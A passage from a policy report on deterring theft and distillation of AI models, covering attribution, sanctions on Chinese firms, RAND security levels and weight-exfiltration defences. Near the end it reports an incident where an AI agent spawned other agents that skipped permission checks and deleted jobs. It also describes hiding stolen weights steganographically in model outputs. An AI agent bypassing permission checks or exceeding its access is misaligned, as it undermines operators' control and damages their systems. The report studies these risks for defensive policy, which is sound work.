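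A model may also change between an attack and the investigation, because developers update their services without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped record that links a behaviour to the exact model and settings that produced it. Such records would have helped OpenAI, which had to work out after the event which of its models had done what. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their whole scheme as a first framework that nobody has yet tested on a body of real investigations.

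### When the thief runs the model

A developer normally has both a model's weights and the records of how it was used. After a theft, the developer can still examine its original weights, but the prompts, outputs and logs from an attack are on the thief's computers, and the thief can delete them.

If a thief had been running a stolen copy of the prototype on private servers during the Hugging Face sequence, OpenAI's monitoring would have raised no alert on 19 July, because nothing unusual would have happened on its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI would have found no stolen credentials and had no reason to contact Hugging Face. The server name in Hugging Face's findings would have belonged to the thief, or to someone whose machine the thief had taken over. There would have been nobody to make an announcement on 21 July. Similarly, if the group behind the November 2025 campaign had been running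 its own copy of Claude, it would not have needed an account, and Anthropic could not have banned it.

The developer's logs could even mislead investigators. Suppose that Hugging Face had suspected OpenAI's model, and that OpenAI had searched its logs and found no trace of the attack. The attacker could have used another model or a stolen copy of OpenAI's, or OpenAI could be lying. Logs can show that a hosted model took part in an attack, but the lack of a record cannot rule out that the developer's weights were stolen.

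Some evidence would survive. Hugging Face could send the recovered logs to several developers and ask each to calculate how likely its own models were to have written them. A developer that had put a statistical watermark in its models' output could look for it if the logs contained enough free text. Both methods require cooperation from companies that might be blamed for the result, and a thief can weaken both by fine-tuning the model.

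The other surviving evidence is what investigators collect after any cyberattack, such as rented servers, reused passwords and payments. This evidence leads to people rather than models, so investigators might identify the thief without learning whose model the thief was running. That could be enough to punish the thief, but not to hold the developer or its government responsible for losing the weights.

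## Can the thief be named and punished?

A government that wants to punish the theft of a model must first establish who did it. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes attributing an intrusion to a machine, to the person who launched the intrusion, and to the party ultimately responsible.

### A machine, a person and a responsible party

Lin illustrates the difference with an invented attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84, but George has taken it over from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's leader, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, at a dinner where they did not discuss hacking, Ivan told Sergey that something at a Defense Department site in San Francisco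 was causing him problems.

Karen's machine is the easiest to find. The victim's logs show its internet address, a lookup service gives a location, and a subpoena to the internet provider may produce a name. But the provider may have deleted its records, or many customers may share one address. If Karen's computer holds software that contacts an address in Greece, investigators need help from the Greek police or a way to hack into the next machine themselves, and the trace can fail at any step.

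An internet address linked to a suspect does not prove that the suspect was at the keyboard, so investigators look for habits that a person keeps across devices. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme to recognise individual hackers in this way.

Server logs can't show whether Ivan meant his complaint over dinner as a request. Informants, intercepted messages and past dealings between Russian officials and criminals might help, but Lin notes that naming the responsible party is also a legal and political judgment. What a government needs to know depends on what it wants to do. It can block an attack once it knows which machines are involved, but it must identify George to prosecute him, and it needs evidence about Ivan before it penalises Russia.

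Lin holds that every attribution carries some uncertainty, which officials usually express in words. The standards for US intelligence analysis define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and treat confidence separately, as a judgment of how good the evidence is. Investigators can therefore be highly confident about a server and much less sure about the government behind it. Attackers can never be sure of staying hidden, and Lin sees that risk as the basis of deterrence in cyberspace.

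### Why the break-in matters more than the model

A model fingerprint identifies the developer of a stolen model, not the thief. If the developer had given each business partner a differently marked copy, the mark would show whose copy was stolen, but investigators would still have to find out whether an employee or an intruder took it.

The break-in provides better evidence. Investigators try to find out which account copied the weights, where the file went, and whether the intruders had used the same software or servers before. Once the file has left the developer's network, intelligence agencies may learn more than forensic examiners. Lin notes that monitoring tools installed in advance reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. Such tools help only against an adversary a government is already watching.

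Such evidence is hard to publish because publishing it may reveal the source. Other governments then have to take the accusation on trust, as they do with Livermore's classified library of nuclear samples.

### Copying without stealing the weights

The nearest real test of naming those who copy AI models involved distillation rather than stolen weights. American developers and the US government say Chinese companies sent American models millions of questions and trained their own models on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competitors.

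These campaigns should be much easier to trace than a theft of weights because every request passes through the developer's servers, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes distillation campaigns by three Chinese AI companies. The companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in total, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so they used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

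| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers; the accounts also shared payment methods |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans |

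Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic published totals and descriptions rather than its logs, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

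Other American companies reported similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google cited an attack on its Gemini model that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took up the accusation in a memorandum to federal agencies. It accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports.

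In June Anthropic accused a much larger company, Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter to two senators in which Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, and more in total than the three earlier campaigns combined. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

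On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted. They also described how the companies hid their requests behind resellers, cloud providers and services that strip out identifying data. If one route was blocked, the requests switched automatically to another.

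The agencies were more cautious about Beijing, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under the intelligence standards, "likely" would mean a probability of no more than 80 per cent, and knowing about a campaign is much less than ordering it. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' view is that China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. In Lin's terms, the agencies named the companies firmly but did not hold the Chinese government responsible for the campaigns.

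A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Chinese officials had responded differently in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports, their counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no commitments.

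### What the accused companies paid

Kratsios's memorandum promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate and develop best practices. It also promised to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International. Lawfare's writers were "underwhelmed". Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June that existing export controls did not cover large-scale distillation.

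The Commerce Department could have put the companies on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling them certain technology. An interagency committee had judged DeepSeek a national security risk, but Freifeld reports that the department held off listing it to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In June the Pentagon did add Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, but that list concerns military ties rather than copying, and Alibaba is contesting the designation.

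The most immediate restriction that month fell on Anthropic, the victim. Two days after the company sent its letter, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could use them. Anthropic responded by temporarily disabling the models worldwide.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had still not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had suggested that companies' own defences might make government action less urgent. In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Beijing was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

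The measures that did advance apply to Chinese companies in general. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts their use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A proposed defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models made by developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. It would also cover Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi, which the September advisory did not accuse.

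These measures may hurt, but they do little to deter copying. A company that expects the same restrictions whether or not it copies American models gains nothing by stopping.

### An insider within reach of the law

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows what happens when a thief can be brought to court. Ding stole files describing the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models, but he took no model weights.

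Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors later raised the count to more than 1,000. During that period, Rongshu, a Chinese technology company, offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to train large AI models, and applied for a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

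Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets after an 11-day trial, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The government had still proved that Ding took the files.

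On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. The reported fine is $25,000 in Business Today and $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

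An employee who copies files is easier to name than an intruder, because the employer knows who holds each account. Ding was also in the United States, yet more than four years passed between the first uploads and the sentence. Someone deciding whether to steal would probably notice the short sentence, although Nagin's work on crime suggests that the near certainty of conviction would matter more.

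The government could not arrest Zhisuan or its investors, so it used sanctions. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a startup incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. It also sanctioned three Chinese entities linked to MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected the next day, denied that stolen secrets had contributed to Chinese AI, and threatened unspecified "necessary measures".

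Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the sanctions entry for one MiraclePlus fund. The entry blocks the fund's property, forbids transactions with it except imports of goods, and limits loans from American banks. Such sanctions are likely to worry an investor who wants foreign partners more than they would worry an intelligence officer with no assets abroad. Anyone who finances a company built on stolen technology can also see from them that investors may be penalized too, if the government can show a link.

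The legal basis was the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, which authorises sanctions on foreigners for significant theft of American trade secrets. It became law in January 2023, but the government did not use it until February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian broker called Operation Zero and two associates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

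The US government has punished hackers more often. Dark Reading reports sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology for its involvement with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American telephone companies. The US Treasury also sanctioned Shanghai Heiying, a company that had employed several known hackers. Someone who broke into a developer's servers to steal weights could also be sanctioned.

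| Penalty | What it does | Recent targets |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Leads to prison and fines if police can arrest the accused | Linwei Ding |
| Trade-secret sanctions | Freeze American assets and block most business with Americans | Operation Zero; Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked entities |
| Cyber sanctions | Freeze American assets | Chinese companies tied to hacking groups |
| Export listing | Requires licences for certain American technology | Chinese computing companies, but by mid-October none over distillation |

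### Did the copying stop?

The distillation campaigns continued after Anthropic and the government began naming companies. Alibaba's alleged campaign started two months after Anthropic had shown publicly that it could trace such traffic, and one day before the White House memorandum. It continued for six weeks after the memorandum. The September advisory accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5, which was one of Anthropic's newest models in June, four months after Anthropic had first named the company.

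In October Anthropic reported further industrial-scale attempts. A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Its examples include papers from 2024 and 2025, so it is better evidence of how common distillation is than of how companies reacted to being named.

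Technical defences appear to have had more effect than accusations. In October Anthropic described changes that stop customers from editing conversation records to extract a model's reasoning, along with a new detection system, lower usage limits and charges for some malicious requests. Zhou reports that, by Anthropic's count, these measures cut the reasoning text copiers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent.

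Some of this has affected Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story from 26 November, reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power. But Z.AI also released a smaller model that week, which it says matches models three or four times as large.

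Defences can harm honest customers, and copiers can get around them. Anthropic put its detector's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that figure applies to accounts, the detector could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest customers. The September advisory suggested that developers quietly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and The Next Web objected that honest customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Copiers can buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale considers much harder to prevent. Anthropic has warned that copiers will move to developers with weaker protection.

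The campaigns show that naming a company achieves little when no penalty follows. They are not evidence that penalties fail, since the government imposed none specifically for distillation. Suppose a developer noticed nine campaigns in ten and identified the right company nine times in ten, but only one identified company in 20 was punished. Then q, the probability that a campaign is punished, would be about 0.04, and the penalty would have to be about 25 times the gain to deter a company that was sure the copying would succeed.

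A government would probably be more willing to punish a theft of weights than distillation, because breaking into a company's servers is plainly a crime and the government already has sanctions for it. But the trade interests that kept DeepSeek off the Entity List would remain if the accused were a large Chinese company. The thief would also be harder to name, because investigators would not have months of account records to study. The defences that slowed distillation would no longer help, because a developer cannot limit how many questions a thief asks a copy running on the thief's own computers.

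## How well can weights be protected, and does protection deter?

Blocking distillation makes stealing the weights more attractive, as Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report. According to a security blog's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also expects theft to become harder to prevent, because developers are spreading their models across more data centres, some less secure than others, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defences can mature.

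### RAND's five levels

Most later work on weight security uses the scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help a thief reach a model's weights. These range from guessing passwords and exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees, picking up electromagnetic signals from equipment and breaking in with weapons. The researchers found real cases of the great majority of these attacks.

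They then sorted attackers into five classes by money, skill and staff. For each kind of attack, the experts scored how likely each class was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company. Eight kinds of attack were probably beyond the three weakest classes but feasible for states. Each security level is the protection needed to stop one class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defence |
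|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, limited access to sensitive files | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them | 2 |
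| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

RAND describes a system at any of its first four security levels as "likely" to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. For the fifth level, SL5, it says only that one could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged that no developer could yet reach that level.

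A thief needs only one way in, so excellent protection against one kind of attack does not make up for poor protection against another. The attackers who breached the password manager LastPass began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. A developer with strong encryption can likewise lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

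The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include, but not on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also considered it unsafe to give more than the low tens of people access to the weights, while others thought such a sharp cut was unnecessary or impractical.

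### What the highest level would take

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements for the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that draws on about 100 engineers and specialists from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but do not necessarily endorse the whole draft. The requirements are meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

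The draft, dated March 2026, adapts 43 controls in ten families from a catalogue published by the US standards agency NIST. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

One control is an air gap, which means the developer trains and runs its protected models on a network with no outside connections. The developer's sites can link to one another, but each link needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw.

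Within that network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that are each housed in a single facility. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so researchers can't try out code interactively next to the weights.

Other controls guard against insiders. Two people with the highest clearance must be present in the protected areas at all times, and everyone else, including outside technicians, needs an escort. Two people must also approve any sensitive operation on the weights. These rules matter because a private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be enough.

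Finally, hardware caps the amount of data that can leave an enclave, whatever an attacker has done to the software.

Under these controls, enclaves at different sites could not connect over a network, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. That could rule out training one model across several data centres, though Thiergart and colleagues speculate that such sites might exchange their results once a day by physical delivery. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a further obstacle because they rely on the host computer to help isolate their memory and are not designed to resist physical attack. Developers must request better security features years ahead, before a chip's design is final.

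The public also cannot reach any part of the protected network, so a developer could not use it to sell access to a model over the internet. The draft is mainly about a company close to automating AI research, for which using its best model internally would be worth more than selling access to it.

In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025), the draft's lead author, said that dividing up information as intelligence agencies do would slow research too much. Thiergart added that American security clearances take too long, that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that few leading engineers want to move to a remote data centre in the desert. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, argues that no existing facility can both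 make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined state.

Even perfect protection of weights would leave a developer's ideas exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, extends the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so anyone who steals them can save years of work.

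Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 kinds of attack on these ideas. Their experts rated human weaknesses, including employees who say too much at conferences or to friends, as highly exploitable by every class of attacker. The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The first three levels of protection are within reach of ordinary companies, but the top two could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A cap on outgoing data gives almost no protection, because an important idea may fit in a few lines of code.

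### Why a large file is hard to steal

Weights are different because a frontier model's file is so large. If a developer lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold a 1-terabyte model, a thief needs

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 1,000 days

or about two years and nine months, to get the whole file out. By then newer models would probably have overtaken it.

Slowing the thief also gives the developer more time to notice the theft, even if its monitoring is poor. Suppose the developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting the leak each day. A thief who needs ten days has a 99 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 1,000 days has a 37 per cent chance.

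When RAND asked its experts about limits on outgoing traffic in 2024, some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Developers have since started using them. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections.

The limit on outbound data has to cover the total from all machines, because a thief who controls many of them can take a little from each. It also works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than its weights, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing answers inside the enclave and sending out only what is needed. They leave open how low the limit should be. Research on compressing models weakens this defence, because a smaller file takes less time to send out.

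A model that serves the public is harder to protect because its answers may total hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

A model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who runs the same model with the same seed should get the same answer, apart from small differences caused by rounding on the chips. Rinberg and colleagues therefore have a separate, trusted server check the answers by estimating how likely each token was to come from an honest run. Unlikely tokens raise an alarm. A thief can avoid detection only by using the few choices that look like normal variation.

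In their test on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check left a thief able to hide data in less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. They apply the result to a 1-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. The check would limit a thief to at most 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model, and the estimate assumes that the thief has not also taken over the checking server. The method checks only the model's answers, so it does not protect against the theft of a backup. It also would not catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour. The same check finds bugs, which gives developers another reason to run it.

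Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. In the fastest, the file is gone before anyone can react. A theft that takes days or weeks gives staff time to step in, and one that takes months or years may yield a model no longer worth having. Their check pushes a careful thief to steal more slowly. A thief who doesn't mind being detected can still try to take the file quickly, and only a firm cap or an automatic shutdown would stop that.

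### How secure are the leading developers?

Anthropic's most recent detailed account of its weight security is a report from August 2026. It says that the company's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several newly discovered software flaws. This is roughly RAND's SL3, although SL3 also covers insider threats. The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, and a rule that only approved programs may run.

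Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop the attackers it had left out. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company nevertheless recommends in its policy that the whole industry adopt stronger protection, with safeguards against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4.

The outside assessments of other developers are from 2025 and say less.

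| Developer | Security claimed, planned or judged | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Roughly SL3, without protection against sophisticated insiders | Its own report, August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | A plan for SL2 once a model could substantially help someone cause mass casualties | Nevo, 2025 |
| OpenAI | No commitment to particular security measures, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism more likely | Nevo, 2025 |
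| Most frontier developers | Finishing SL2 or moving to SL3, a few perhaps starting on SL4, some much lower | Thiergart's informal estimate, May 2025 |

Nevo was describing what the companies had promised, and their actual security may have been better. Thiergart noted that most people regarded Google as a leader in security, despite Linwei Ding's theft. Neither gives a security level for xAI or Meta. But if Anthropic was right in August 2026, none of these companies had reached SL4, the level meant to stop state hackers.

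A company can also be wrong about its own protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in the same report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on traffic from outside contractors who rate the models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. This failure did not involve weights, but a similar mistake could disable both a control on weights and the log that would reveal a theft.

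Another incident in the report took place on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, where an employee had given an AI agent an open-ended task. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI, and outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. An agent that quietly copied files would not have caused such a disruption. According to rud.is, Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee.

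### Thefts and near-thefts

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The known cases are lesser ones, such as the Mistral leak and the break-in at Fireworks AI.

In April 2026, outsiders used one of Anthropic's most closely held models without having its weights. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. This was an early version of a model that Anthropic offers only by invitation because of its hacking abilities. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. It reported that nobody had accessed the weights or any customer data.

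Because the model stayed on Anthropic's systems, the company could end the access by cancelling the key, which would not have worked against a stolen copy. The case also shows that a company may be slow to notice misuse on a system it controls. In two weeks, a thief could take all of a 1-terabyte file at 100 gigabytes a day, but less than 2 per cent of it at 1 gigabyte a day.

The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep quiet, for the same reasons a state might hide the loss of nuclear material.

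### What protection adds to deterrence

Better security and monitoring reduce the penalty a government needs to threaten. Suppose that a thief has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a poorly guarded model, and that the three chances behind q are as before: 0.5 for noticing, 0.5 for naming the right thief and 0.3 for following through. Leaving out the cost of trying, the penalty must exceed

0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3) = about 11 times the gain

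Now suppose that the developer improves its defences, so that the thief succeeds only 20 per cent of the time and the developer notices 90 per cent of attempts. The penalty then needs to exceed only

0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3) = about 1.5 times the gain

Most of the difference comes from the thief's lower chance of success. If the developer improved only its monitoring, the penalty needed to deter theft would still be about six times the thief's gain. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why denial is worth paying for even if the government is no more willing to punish thieves than before.

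Strong defences also make an attempt more expensive. The draft SL5 standard assumes an operation that might cost $1 billion, ten times what Banerjee imagined a state might pay for stolen weights. At those figures, the cost alone would deter an attacker. But a state may value an unreleased model far more, and the operation may cost it much less. RAND points out that intelligence services reuse tools and undisclosed software flaws across many operations, so each extra operation costs them relatively little.

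Good security could also help investigators identify the thief. Almost anyone might have stolen weights from a developer at SL1, but if the developer had really reached SL4, the main suspects would be its own staff and the few states capable of a top-priority operation. Investigators tracing bomb-grade uranium have a similar advantage, because few countries can make it. This list of suspects would be less reliable if the developer wrongly believed it was at SL4, and it will grow longer if AI gives criminals skills that only states have today.

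These advantages deter only attackers who know about them. Anthropic publishes its list of ten controls, but it has blacked out caveats on six of them and does not say which six. That is sensible, since publishing a weakness invites attack, but it leaves both attackers and customers unsure how strong the controls are. If trusted outsiders certified a developer's security level, attackers could learn that theft would be hard without learning where the gaps are.

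Security levels could also help decide whether a developer whose weights were stolen was careless or unlucky, the question that a negligence doctrine for nuclear material left open. If a criminal group stole the weights of a dangerous model from a developer that had stayed at SL1, few people would call the developer unlucky. A developer at SL4 that lost its weights to a top-priority operation by a major state would have a much better defence. RAND did not intend its levels for this purpose, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Whether the law requires any particular level is a separate question.

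The draft SL5 standard has a serious weakness as a basis for judging blame, because it lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions. Graham Allison's proposed gold standard for nuclear material, by contrast, depended on states letting outsiders check.

A standard also can't make companies adopt it. Nevo argues that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm a compromised model could cause, and that developers who spend heavily on security fall behind competitors who don't. If only some developers adopt the standard, a thief who would accept any frontier model can steal from one that hasn't.

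## Is a state responsible for what others do with a model stolen from its territory?

Suppose a foreign crime group copies the weights of an American company's model and uses the copy to shut down hospitals in Brazil. Brazil may never catch the group, so it may seek redress from the United States. The United States once warned other states that it would hold them "fully accountable" over nuclear material, but making such a threat does not give a state a legal claim. Only if the United States had itself broken international law could Brazil take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation.

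### When an act counts as a state's own

Lawyers usually start from articles drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Under these articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Brazil would therefore have to attribute the attack to the United States, but none of the grounds for attribution applies when outsiders stole the model.

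A state is responsible for the actions of its organs, such as its army, ministries and courts, even when officials acting in their official capacity exceed their authority. Neither the crime group nor the private developer is an organ of the United States. The answer could change if the government ran the laboratory and an official on duty misused the model.

A state is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case is Nicaragua's suit against the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington armed and funded. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for its own support but not for everything the contras did, because general dependence and support were not enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test, "overall control", but even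 that required a state to help plan and supervise operations as well as pay for them. Since arming a group does not by itself make a state responsible for the group's attacks, having a model stolen by the group certainly does not.

Finally, a state can become responsible by acknowledging and adopting someone else's conduct as its own. A government that announces a theft and condemns the attack does the opposite. A separate article covers a state that knowingly helps another state break the law, but the United States did not knowingly help, and the crime group is not a state.

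The same rules work well when a government is behind the attack. If a state's intelligence officers stole the model and carried out the attack, that state would be responsible. A government would also be responsible if it had ordered an allied group to attack, supplied the model and staged a theft as cover, provided the victim could prove it.

### The duty not to allow harm knowingly

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the ICJ inferred from indirect evidence that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible by 11 votes to 5 (*Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, 1949).

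Albania breached its duty by failing to tell shipping about the minefield or warn the approaching ships. IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) bases that duty on three principles: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The court later ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, a debt Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

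Lawyers call a state's obligation concerning its territory "due diligence." *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. Control of the territory does not by itself prove that the state knew. A state that takes reasonable action has met its obligation even if the harm occurs.

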